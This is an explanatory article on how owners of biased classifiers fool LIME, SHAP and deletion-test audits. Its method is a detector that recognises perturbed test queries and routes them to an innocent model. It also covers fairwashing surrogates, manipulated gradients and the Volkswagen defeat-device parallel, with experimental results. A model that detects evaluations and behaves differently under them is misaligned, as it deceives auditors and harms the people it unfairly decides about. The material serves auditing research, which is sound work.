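# Classifiers that detect perturbed inputs to fool LIME, SHAP and deletion tests

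## How perturbation tests question a model

A perturbation test is a way to find out which features of an input a machine-learning model uses. The tester alters the input, runs the model again and estimates each feature's importance from the change in the output. Two widely used examples, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), are explainers, meaning they assign each feature a share in a single prediction. Deletion tests, which researchers mostly apply to text models, remove words and record how far the model's confidence falls. The tester doesn't need to know how the model computes its answers, so these methods suit people who suspect a model of discriminating by race or gender but have no right to inspect its internals.

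### An audit from outside

Banks, insurers and courts use classifiers, models that sort cases into classes such as good and bad credit risks. An auditor wants to know whether a classifier uses a sensitive feature, meaning one that should play no part in the decision, such as race or gender. Often the auditor has only black-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines as the freedom to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. The auditor cannot see the weights, source code or training data. Each input the auditor sends is called a query.

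*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a typical fairness audit, in which the auditor queries a provider's model on a set of people from two groups. The model gives every input a 0 or a 1, and the provider passes if the rates of positive decisions in the two groups differ by no more than a fixed tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes auditors who receive only the model's decisions from those who also receive its confidence scores.

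A gap between racial groups could come from a rule that uses race, or from one that uses income in a population where income differs by race, and the gap alone does not show which. Explainers appeal to auditors because they seem to distinguish the two. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) gives the example of a refused home loan. If SHAP or LIME shows that gender contributed most to the refusal, the paper concludes that the model is clearly biased and must be corrected. Financial supervisors have also taken up the idea. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, cite international guidance under which insurers might deploy a complex AI system only together with a tool such as LIME or Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. The same guidance says users should recognise the limits of such tools.

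The test finds something in the loan example, but auditors also get clean results, in which the test does not report the sensitive feature as important. What they can conclude from a clean result depends partly on who owns the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) assume an unfriendly owner who wants to use a biased classifier for parole, bail or credit decisions. The owner must let customers and regulators query it, and will probably lose their approval if they detect the bias.

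Slack and colleagues ran their experiments on three public data sets. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used the same three to test defences in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (2021).

The news organisation ProPublica collected the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The data include each defendant's criminal history, time in jail and prison, demographic details and scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Each defendant is labelled as high or low risk. The sensitive feature is race, and 51.4% of the defendants are African-American.

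The Communities and Crime dataset covers 1,994 US communities, with about a hundred social, economic and policing features for each. The label records whether a community's violent crime rate is above the median. The sensitive feature is the percentage of the population that is white, which ranges from 2.68% to 99.63%.

The German Credit dataset contains financial and personal details of 1,000 loan applicants, 70% of whom are labeled good customers. The sensitive feature is gender, and 69% of the applicants are men.

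### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method designed to explain a single prediction of any classifier. A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole, but a linear formula, which people can read, may approximate it well enough in a small neighbourhood of one case.

Suppose the case $x$ is a COMPAS defendant. LIME first makes noisy copies of $x$, 5,000 by default. According to the LIME software's documentation, it alters a numerical feature by drawing a random number from a normal distribution and rescaling it with that feature's mean and spread in the training data. For a categorical feature, it draws a category according to how often each occurs in that data. The default settings also divide each numerical feature into four ranges. With this setting, LIME picks a range at random and then a value inside it, as *Looking Deeper into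 Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains. With or without the ranges, LIME draws each feature independently of the others.

Next LIME sends each copy $z$ to the model and records the output $f(z)$. It then weights the copies by their closeness to the original case, using

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. A copy that differs from the defendant in every respect hardly counts. The last step fits a linear model $g$ to the recorded outputs by choosing the $g$ that minimises

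$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z')\bigr]^2+\Omega(g).$$

$z'$ is a simplified description of the copy. It records which words remain in a text, or whether each value in a table is still in the same range as the original. The sum is a squared error weighted by closeness. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated formulas, for instance by capping the number of features. The auditor then reads the coefficients of $g$. A large coefficient on race means that, among the copies near this defendant, changing race was associated with a change in the model's output.

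This usually works on a model that applies the same rule whether or not it is being tested. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to a feature the model ignores, and that its coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the true ones. When Slack and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that used only race, it returned −0.42 for race and 0.0 for everything else for one COMPAS defendant.

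Garreau and von Luxburg found that some choices of $\sigma$ make a coefficient zero, and that LIME produces misleading artefacts on models built from decision trees. An audit that uses LIME can therefore find no problem because of the chosen $\sigma$, even when nobody has tried to deceive the auditor.

### Kernel SHAP

SHAP is based on the game theory problem of dividing a team's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, gives each player the average of what they add when they join, taken over all the orders in which the team could assemble. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this to models by treating the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

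To work out what a feature adds, SHAP has to run the model without it, and most models cannot accept a blank. The SHAP documentation describes the way round this. The user supplies background data, a set of reference cases, and SHAP replaces the value of a "missing" feature with the values that the feature takes in those cases. Write $v(S)$ for the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values from the case $x$ and all the others come from the $n$ background cases $b$:

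$$v(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}).$$

With $F$ for the set of all features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the change in output when SHAP restores the feature's true value. The fraction in front is the proportion of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

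These shares add up to the prediction for this case minus the average prediction over the background data, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Because this total is fixed, if one feature's share falls, the shares of other features must rise to make up the difference.

In an invented example, a 45-year-old African-American defendant has 15 prior convictions. For every input, real or perturbed, the model outputs 1 (high risk) if the defendant is African-American and 0 otherwise. The background data consist of a white 19-year-old with no convictions and an African-American 30-year-old with two.

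| Kept from the defendant | Query filled from the first person | Query filled from the second person | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | white, 19, 0 convictions | African-American, 30, 2 | 0.5 |
| age | white, 45, 0 | African-American, 45, 2 | 0.5 |
| convictions | white, 19, 15 | African-American, 30, 15 | 0.5 |
| age, convictions | white, 45, 15 | African-American, 45, 15 | 0.5 |
| race | African-American, 19, 0 | African-American, 30, 2 | 1 |
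| race, age | African-American, 45, 0 | African-American, 45, 2 | 1 |
| race, convictions | African-American, 19, 15 | African-American, 30, 15 | 1 |
| everything | African-American, 45, 15 | African-American, 45, 15 | 1 |

Race can be added to four sets of features: the empty set, age alone, convictions alone, and both together. Each time, adding it raises the average output from 0.5 to 1. The weights for the four sets are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1, so race's share is 0.5. Adding age or convictions never changes the output, so both get zero. Race correctly receives the whole difference between the prediction of 1 and the background average of 0.5.

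Three features give eight sets. A hundred features, as in Communities and Crime, give $2^{100}$, and nobody can run them all. Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's shortcut. They proved that a weighted regression of the same form as LIME's recovers the Shapley values, provided that a query which keeps $k$ of $M$ features has the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

This weight is largest for queries that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. With seven features, a query that hides one of them has ten times the weight of a query that hides three. Kernel SHAP can estimate the shares from a sample of the possible sets. By default, it evaluates the model $2M+2048$ times for each prediction.

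Filling the gaps from background data assumes that the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define the SHAP value through a conditional average, such as the model's average output for defendants who are 45 and have 15 convictions. The practical version drops the condition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only when the features really are independent. Estimating the conditional version keeps the calculation close to real data, but it is harder and changes what counts as relying on a feature.

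### Deletion tests

A text classifier has words where the COMPAS model has columns, and the natural alteration is to take some of them away. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that read text, gave two such tests their standard form. Both start from a rationale, a set of words that supposedly supports the model's output. Let $m(x)_j$ be the model's confidence in the class $j$ that it predicts for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

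$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the tester deletes only the rationale, so a high score suggests that those words mattered. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when the tester keeps the rationale and deletes the rest, so a score near zero suggests that the rationale alone could carry the prediction. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*.

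Hsia and colleagues illustrate comprehensiveness with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." If the model is 0.7 confident that the review is positive, and 0.4 confident after the tester removes the explanatory words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the model were, say, 0.65 confident when given only those words, sufficiency, as DeYoung and colleagues define it, would be 0.05.

Scores on real data are often smaller. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words from the benchmark's movie reviews, in portions growing from the top 1% to the top 50%. The model's confidence fell by an average of 0.187 when LIME ranked the words and 0.058 when the ranking was random.

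DeYoung and colleagues meant these scores for grading explanations, but an auditor can apply the same subtraction to a sensitive word. If deleting "she" from a loan application barely changes the model's confidence, the word's comprehensiveness is near zero, and the test finds no sign that the model relies on it.

### Inputs nobody submitted

All three methods send the model inputs that don't come from any real applicant or defendant. In an example from Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, a data set records the size and price of houses, and SHAP is explaining the model's output for a large house. To hide the price, SHAP replaces it with prices from the background data. Some of these are low, so some queries describe a large house at a low price. Such an input is a splice, which combines feature values from one case with values from another. The data include large houses and low prices, but seldom together.

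The invented defendant above yields splices of the same kind. Two of the queries describe a 19-year-old with 15 prior convictions, a combination a court would hardly ever see. Others, such as the African-American 45-year-old with two convictions, could be real defendants. So only some splices are off-distribution, meaning very unlikely to occur among the real cases the model decides. Splices are off-distribution more often when the features are closely related, because real cases then fill only a thin region of the possible inputs, called the data manifold, and swapping one value is likely to produce an input outside it.

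LIME also produces inputs unlike real data, but in a different way. It draws each feature separately, which breaks the link between age and criminal record among real defendants, and its noise can give someone 2.7 convictions. Deleting words turns the movie review into "I this movie. The acting is." Hsia and colleagues note that such fragments do not generally resemble natural documents.

Slack and colleagues perturbed the COMPAS cases the way LIME does to see how visibly the copies differ from the originals. They plotted both together in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into the few directions along which the data vary most. Even in two dimensions, the copies spread out very differently from the real defendants. A program that can use all the columns has more information for telling them apart than the plot shows.

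Perturbation tests can mislead even when the model's owner is honest. A model's outputs far from its training data may have little to do with how it decides real cases, and a drop in confidence after words are deleted can be due as much to the oddness of the remaining text as to the loss of those words. A dishonest owner can exploit the difference between real and perturbed inputs by building a scaffolded classifier, which gives a biased model's answer on inputs it classifies as real and an unbiased model's answer on the rest.

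## A classifier that switches when it recognises a test

A scaffolded classifier contains two complete models and a third program that chooses between them. Slack and colleagues write $f$ for the biased model, which the owner wants to use on real people, and $\psi$ (psi) for an innocent model, whose answers don't depend on the sensitive feature. The third part is the detector, which sorts inputs into real cases and test queries. The scaffolded classifier $e$ follows the rule

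$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Customers and regulators can query only $e$. It accepts the same inputs as an ordinary classifier and returns one answer for each, so they can't tell from the form of its answers that it combines two models.

### The three parts

Any model can serve as $f$. Slack and colleagues used extreme ones that depend only on a sensitive feature. On the COMPAS data, $f$ outputs 1 (high risk) for African-American defendants and 0 for everyone else. On the German Credit data, it depends only on gender. These rules are too crude for any sensible real use, but they make the experiments easy to interpret, because a correct explanation has to rank the sensitive feature first.

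For COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, $\psi$ uses invented columns that were added to the data and have no correlation with race. In some experiments it copies one of these columns, and in others it outputs 1 when exactly one of two columns is 1. For German Credit, $\psi$ uses a real column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The owner has a reason to choose $\psi$ carefully, because an explanation of $e$ will display the features that $\psi$ uses. A lender looks prudent if its model seems to depend on the loan rate, but would have to answer questions about an apparent dependence on a meaningless column.

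The detector is the part that can fail. Slack and colleagues' rule uses $f$ when $x$ comes from the distribution of real data, but the owner has only a sample from that distribution, which has no sharp boundary. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja therefore write the rule with an explicit decision model, which outputs 1 for inputs it classifies as real and 0 for the rest, and can be wrong about either. To train the detector, Slack and colleagues perturbed real cases as LIME or SHAP would, labelled the originals and the perturbed versions, and fitted a standard classifier to both. The owner needs some real data and has to know how the auditor's explainer generates its queries, which is not hard to learn when the explainer is public software.

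The owner has two aims. The first is high fidelity, so $e$ should agree with $f$ on as many real cases as possible, because the owner gains nothing from a biased model that is seldom used. The second is an explanation that looks innocent. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), a shorter account of the construction, requires only that the explainer not rank the sensitive feature highly. Race can keep a small share of the attribution, as long as other features have larger shares.

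### Why a detector can recognise queries

Slack and colleagues plotted COMPAS cases with LIME's perturbed copies and concluded from the plot that recognising a perturbed input is not hard. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja drew the same kind of plot and came to the same conclusion.

Most of the difference between the copies and the real cases comes from broken dependencies between features. Suppose a data set has ten pairs of yes/no columns, each column is "yes" half the time, and the two columns of a pair agree in every real case. LIME draws each column separately, so a given pair agrees in only half of the copies, and all ten pairs agree in about one copy in a thousand. A detector that looks at pairs would therefore recognise almost all the copies, even though each value looks ordinary when the columns are checked one at a time.

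SHAP's splices are harder to recognise than LIME's copies. A splice breaks a pair only if it keeps one column from the real case, takes the other from the background data, and the two people differ. If SHAP keeps each column with a probability of one half, about 6% of its splices leave all ten pairs intact, compared with 0.1% of LIME's copies. If it replaces just one of the twenty columns, half of the splices leave every pair intact. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to these single-column replacements, which are among the hardest splices to detect.

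Slack and colleagues used the centres of ten clusters of cases as background data, a common practice that makes the owner's task a little easier. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that a cluster centre is not necessarily a valid case from the real distribution, so a query filled with its values can look odd even when SHAP keeps none of the applicant's values.

### Two applicants

A small invented example shows how switching models affects the Shapley shares. A lender's model has three features, each 0 or 1. Race is 1 for members of the group the lender wants to exclude, coin is the result of a coin toss recorded for each applicant, and age is 1 for people over 40. An output of 1 means the lender refuses the loan. The biased model $f$ outputs the value of race, and the innocent model $\psi$ outputs the value of coin. SHAP uses a single background case, the reference, and the detector flags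 every input except the applicant's own. If the lender used $f$ alone, SHAP would give race a share of 1 and the other features 0 for both applicants below.

The first applicant is (1, 1, 1), in the order race, coin, age, and the reference is (0, 0, 0).

| Kept from the applicant | Query (race, coin, age) | Model that answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0, 0) | $\psi$ | 0 |
| race | (1, 0, 0) | $\psi$ | 0 |
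| coin | (0, 1, 0) | $\psi$ | 1 |
| age | (0, 0, 1) | $\psi$ | 0 |
| race, coin | (1, 1, 0) | $\psi$ | 1 |
| race, age | (1, 0, 1) | $\psi$ | 0 |
| coin, age | (0, 1, 1) | $\psi$ | 1 |
| everything | (1, 1, 1) | $f$ | 1 |

The output equals the coin in all eight rows, so restoring the coin always raises the output from 0 to 1, and restoring race or age never changes it. The shares are therefore 1 for coin, 0 for race and 0 for age. In the last row the output comes from $f$, but $\psi$ would also have refused this applicant, so the switch doesn't change the output. The explanation attributes the refusal entirely to the coin, although the lender refused the loan because of race.

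The second case is a separate one, with its own detector. The applicant is (1, 0, 1) and the reference is (0, 1, 0).

| Kept from the applicant | Query (race, coin, age) | Model that answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 1, 0) | $\psi$ | 1 |
| race | (1, 1, 0) | $\psi$ | 1 |
| coin | (0, 0, 0) | $\psi$ | 0 |
| age | (0, 1, 1) | $\psi$ | 1 |
| race, coin | (1, 0, 0) | $\psi$ | 0 |
| race, age | (1, 1, 1) | $\psi$ | 1 |
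| coin, age | (0, 0, 1) | $\psi$ | 0 |
| everything | (1, 0, 1) | $f$ | 1 |

This time $\psi$ would have granted the applicant the loan, and $f$ refuses it. Restoring the coin lowers the output by 1 when nothing else has been restored (weight 1/3), when only race has (1/6) and when only age has (1/6). It changes nothing when both have been restored, so the coin's share is −2/3. Restoring race changes the output only when the coin and age have already been restored. This step raises the output by 1 and has a weight of 1/3, so race gets 1/3. Age gets 1/3 in the same way.

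Race now has a share because of local accuracy, which fixes the total of the shares. The outputs for the applicant and the reference are both 1, so that total is 0. Under $\psi$ alone the coin would have had −1 and the others nothing. The scaffolded classifier's answer to the real applicant is higher by 1, and that 1 has to go somewhere. It enters the calculation only through the complete set of features, which has a weight of $1/M$ in the share of each of the $M$ features. Hence, when a detector flags every query except the applicant,

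$$\phi_i(e)=\phi_i(\psi)+\frac{f(x)-\psi(x)}{M}.$$

Some of the bias therefore shows up in the SHAP values, for exactly those applicants whose outcome it changed. But the values don't single out race, because age, which neither model uses, receives just as much, and the coin still has the largest share in absolute terms. The amount each feature receives also shrinks as features are added. It would be 1/7 with the seven features that Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja list for COMPAS, and 1/100 with the hundred in Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues say SHAP was harder to fool than LIME in some of their experiments because of local accuracy. LIME's regression need not reproduce the model's output for the case it explains, so it doesn't have to spread the difference over the features.

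### When the detector is wrong

With a perfect detector, and queries that never resembled real cases, the owner could have both high fidelity and innocent-looking explanations. Real detectors sometimes mistake a real applicant for a query, in which case $\psi$ determines the decision and fidelity may fall. They also mistake some queries for real applicants, and the explainer then receives the output of $f$ and picks up some of $f$'s dependence on race.

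These detectors usually produce a score, and the owner sets the threshold above which an input counts as a test. A high threshold preserves more of the biased decisions but lets more test queries reach $f$. Lowering it helps keep the bias out of the explanation, but sends more unusual real people to $\psi$. A real 19-year-old with 15 prior convictions, for example, might well get the innocent model's answer.

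Fidelity understates how often the detector errs, because $\psi$ sometimes gives the same answer as $f$ by chance. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of real cases and $\psi$ is a fair coin, $\psi$ and $f$ still agree on about half of those cases, so fidelity is about 90%.

Sometimes no detector can satisfy both aims, because the scaffolded classifier receives only the features and must return the same output for the same input, whether an auditor or a customer sends it. Suppose the two applicants above go to the same lender, and SHAP explains the first one. One of its queries keeps race and age and takes the coin from the reference, which gives (1, 0, 1), the same input as the second applicant. If the detector classifies both applicants as real, $f$ returns 1 for this query where $\psi$ would have returned 0, and the first applicant's shares become 2/3 for coin, 1/6 for race and 1/6 for age.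 If the owner makes the detector flag (1, 0, 1), the first applicant's explanation again gives race no share, but the second applicant gets the loan.

So the construction depends on the explainer's queries having little overlap with the real cases. The overlap varies between explainers and data sets, and an auditor can increase it by choosing queries that resemble real people.

### Other ways to make a biased model look fair

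Several deceptions can make an unfair model look fair, and a check that exposes one can miss another, so an auditor needs to know which one is possible in a given audit. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes platforms that answer audit queries differently from regular traffic from platforms that justify unfair decisions with fair-looking explanations. The scaffolded classifier does the former, as does the platform in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), which shows the auditor a fair model and later replaces it with a more accurate but possibly unfair one. An auditor who kept a copy of the audited model could discover that replacement, but the same check would miss a scaffolded classifier. The copy would match the deployed version perfectly, since $e$ is the same function before, during and after the audit.

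A backdoor also makes a model switch its behaviour according to the input. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes it as a flaw that makes a model predict wrongly on inputs with a trigger, a specific pattern known to the attacker. The attacker usually plants the backdoor by tampering with the training data. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier recognises an otter with or without a small sticker in the picture, but the sticker drastically changes the map that shows which parts of the image mattered. Somebody has to add that sticker, whereas the owner of a scaffolded classifier never touches the auditor's inputs, because the explainer itself produces the oddities that the detector picks up.

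The second half of the 2021 paper by Slack and colleagues describes something close to a backdoor in counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected person what changes would have led to approval. The researchers trained a neural network on Communities and Crime so that a standard search found changes of nearly equal cost for the protected group (35.68) and for everyone else (35.31). When they added a small fixed vector to the inputs of people outside the protected group, the cost for those people fell to 1.76. An auditor who runs the search on the unaltered inputs gets a correct result for those inputs, but would be wrong to assume that everybody will face the same search, because the owner can secretly add the vector for the people it favours.

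**A surrogate offered as the explanation.** Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, consider a company that leaves its unfair model exactly as it is. The company searches for a second, simpler model, a short list of if-then rules, that imitates the decisions fairly well but treats the groups more equally. It then shows the rules to the auditor as an account of how it decides. Their search method, LaundryML, looks for rule lists that minimise

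$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K,$$

where disagreement is the share of cases on which the rules and the real model differ, unfairness is the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions, and $K$ is the number of rules. Raising $\beta$ buys a fairer appearance at the price of a worse imitation.

The experiments used US census data, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and ProPublica's data on reoffending. The real model for the census data had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The best rule list agreed with it on 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 0.058, so disagreeing on about a tenth of cases removed more than half of the gap. On the reoffending data, agreement was 74.8% and the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080. The company can also explain one refusal at a time, which is easier. For each of the 2,634 women rejected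 in the census experiment, LaundryML's strongest fairness setting produced a rule list that matched the real model's decision and had no gap.

In this deception, the company writes a false explanation, citing rules that did not make the decisions. This works even if the auditor never queries the real model. If the auditor could run LIME on that model, the surrogate would not protect the company, because the model has no detector and would process the auditor's queries like any others.

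Testing a surrogate on people the company did not have in mind may not expose it. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four data sets and four types of model. They built surrogates with at most half of the real model's unfairness, and these still agreed with the real model on more than 92% of the census cases and more than 81% of the COMPAS cases. Agreement was similar for a new group of people. A surrogate that they fitted to a neural network agreed with it on 95% of cases, and with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of honesty. The paper suggests that a more useful measure is how much unfairness varies among all the simple models that imitate the real one well. If the range is wide, as it was for the census data, a dishonest company has many fair-looking surrogates to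 choose from.

**Misleading gradients.** The third relative of the scaffolded classifier targets explanations that use derivatives. They measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes by a tiny amount, starting from a real case. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate the problem with a bank that scores applicants by gender and income, with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income, and changes the score to

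$$0.9\,\text{gender}+0.1\,\text{income}+1000\,(0.4\,\text{income}-\text{taxes}).$$

For every real applicant the last bracket is zero, so no decision changes. But the slopes are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. Anyone who judges importance by the slopes will conclude that the bank relies on income and taxes and hardly on gender.

Their theorem generalises this trick. Let the real cases lie on a data manifold $S$ with $d$ dimensions, inside an input space with $D$ features. Take any classifier $g$ with bounded derivatives, and any target explanation $h$ that the owner would like people to see. Then there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that gives the same output as $g$ for every case on $S$, and whose slopes satisfy

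$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(\nabla_i\,\tilde g(x)-h_i(x)\bigr)^2\le\frac{d}{D}\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ on } S.$$

The proof splits the directions at a real case into $d$ that run along the manifold and $D-d$ that lead away from it. The outputs on real cases determine only the slopes along the manifold, so $\tilde g$ must have the same ones as $g$. Anders and colleagues prove that a smooth function exists with the required outputs on the manifold and any chosen slopes away from it, and the owner sets those slopes equal to the target. Anders and colleagues also rescale so that no slope exceeds 0.5 in size. Each of the $d$ fixed slopes then differs from the target by at most 1 and the rest match it exactly, so the average squared error is at most $d/D$. If data with 1,000 features varied in only 20 directions, the error would be at most 0.02.

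The theorem guarantees that $\tilde g$ exists but does not show how to build it for a neural network, so the researchers approximated it by training. They trained image classifiers to produce explanation maps in the shape of the number 42. The resulting maps closely resembled a 42 whatever the picture showed, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The manipulation worked on all the explanation methods they tried, including integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance backwards through the network.

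Here the bank or the auditor can produce the explanation with a standard method, and the slopes it reports are correct. The mistake is to infer that a steep slope matters to real applicants, who never move in that direction because nobody's taxes change while their income stays the same. The scaffolded classifier also relies on the fact that real cases don't constrain what a model does away from the manifold. But it changes its behaviour at some distance from the manifold, where LIME and SHAP query the model, and it needs a detector to separate the two regions, while the bank's formula has no detector or second model.

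### The comparison with the Volkswagen fraud

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja call the deception "dieselgate-like", after the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) cites the same case as a reason not to assume that an audited company is acting in good faith. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides and also attracted enough customers, so they wrote software that recognised the standard published driving cycles of the official test. When the software detected a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limits, but on the road it ran in another mode and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

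US law calls such software a defeat device. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with one, from model years 2009 to 2016. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the signals the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

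The road mode corresponds to $f$, the test mode to $\psi$, and the software that reads the steering wheel to the detector. In both cases the examiners take the measurement themselves and get it right, but they wrongly assume that the object behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Detector errors also have consequences in both cases. Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware failures, and the engineers suspected that driving in test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when it recognised a test, and they added the steering-wheel angle to improve the recognition.

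The comparison is weaker on how the test is recognised. The official driving cycle was a fixed, published routine whose known parameters the software could match, whereas LIME and SHAP generate new queries for every case, and the detector recognises them because they generally look unlike real data. The car could also use signals unrelated to emissions, such as a steering wheel that never turned. A scaffolded classifier receives only the feature values, so an auditor who sends realistic inputs gives it much less evidence of a test.

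The way the fraud came to light is harder for an auditor of classifiers to copy. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements that differed substantially from the test-stand results. High emissions on the road were themselves the violation, so regulators had a case once they could confirm the measurements. An auditor who collects a lender's real decisions may find that the lender refuses one racial group more often, but that gap alone doesn't prove that the model uses race.

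## Experiments on crime and credit data

Slack and colleagues built scaffolded classifiers for COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and German Credit. They used a random 90% of each data set to build the classifiers and explained predictions for the other 10%, which came to about 617 defendants, 199 communities and 100 loan applicants.

The researchers built one classifier to fool LIME and another to fool SHAP, each with its own detector. Both detectors were random forests, a standard type of classifier that takes a vote among decision trees, in this case 100. The researchers ran both explainers with their default settings, except that they turned off LIME's division of numerical features into ranges.

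*Fooling LIME and SHAP* ranks the features by the size of their attributions for every held-out case and counts how often each one comes first, second or third. Both explainers put the sensitive feature first when applied to the biased model $f$ alone, so any change in the ranking comes from the scaffolding around $f$.

### What the explainers reported

The table shows how often the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first. The two middle columns differ in whether the innocent model $\psi$ used one unrelated feature or two.

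| Data set | Explainer | One feature | Two features | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 100% | nearly all | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 100% | nearly all | 100% |
| German Credit | LIME | 91% | not tested | 100% |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | SHAP | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The 91% for German Credit has a slightly different meaning, as it is the share of applicants for whom the loan rate ranked first. Gender did not necessarily rank first for the remaining 9%.

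LIME failed almost completely. The sensitive feature ranked second or third only about as often as features that neither model uses, so reading further down the list would not have helped an auditor. For the COMPAS defendant whose race had a LIME coefficient of −0.42 under $f$ alone, scaffolding changed that coefficient to 0.0 and gave the invented column a coefficient of 0.42 instead.

SHAP did better, especially against two unrelated features, which Slack and colleagues attribute to local accuracy. A small calculation shows how the second feature makes it easier for race to rank first. Suppose $\psi$ copies one column that is 0 or 1 equally often in the background data. Its average output is then 0.5 and its output for the defendant is 0 or 1, so the column gets the whole difference, a share of size 0.5. Now suppose $\psi$ outputs 1 when exactly one of two such columns is 1. Knowing one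 column leaves the average at 0.5, while knowing both determines the output, so the columns split the difference and each get a share of size 0.25. If some of $f$'s outputs enter the calculation, race needs a share of just over 0.25 to rank first, instead of more than 0.5.

Some descriptions overstate these results. The introduction to the 2020 paper states that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test case, but the paper's SHAP figures contradict this. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both explainers as "comprehensively deceived", which fits LIME much better than SHAP.

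### Reading the percentages as an auditor

A success rate of 84% per case still leaves race as the top feature for about 99 of the 617 defendants. With two unrelated features, the number rises to about 204. An auditor who reads one explanation will probably miss the bias, but one who draws ten at random from the 84% version has about an 83% chance of finding at least one with race at the top. A tally over the whole test set would show race first for one defendant in six. A lender or court that wants to hide the bias from such a tally needs a success rate much higher than 84%. The LIME versions reached such a rate on COMPAS and on the crime data, as did the one-feature SHAP version on the crime data, so reading more explanations would not have helped an auditor in those cases.

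That last attack had a fidelity of 75%, so its decisions departed from the biased rule $f$ for a quarter of the held-out communities, or about 50. Since $\psi$ agrees with $f$ about half the time by chance, the detector must have sent about half of all real communities to $\psi$. A detector that flags so many real inputs will also flag most of SHAP's queries, which may be why race disappeared so completely from the explanations. On COMPAS, where fidelity was 91%, the same reasoning implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 18% of the defendants.

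The owner therefore discriminated less than intended, but the decisions not made by the biased rule were random with respect to anything relevant.

### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues also trained a range of better and worse detectors on COMPAS and recorded how often race came first with each. They measured quality by the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

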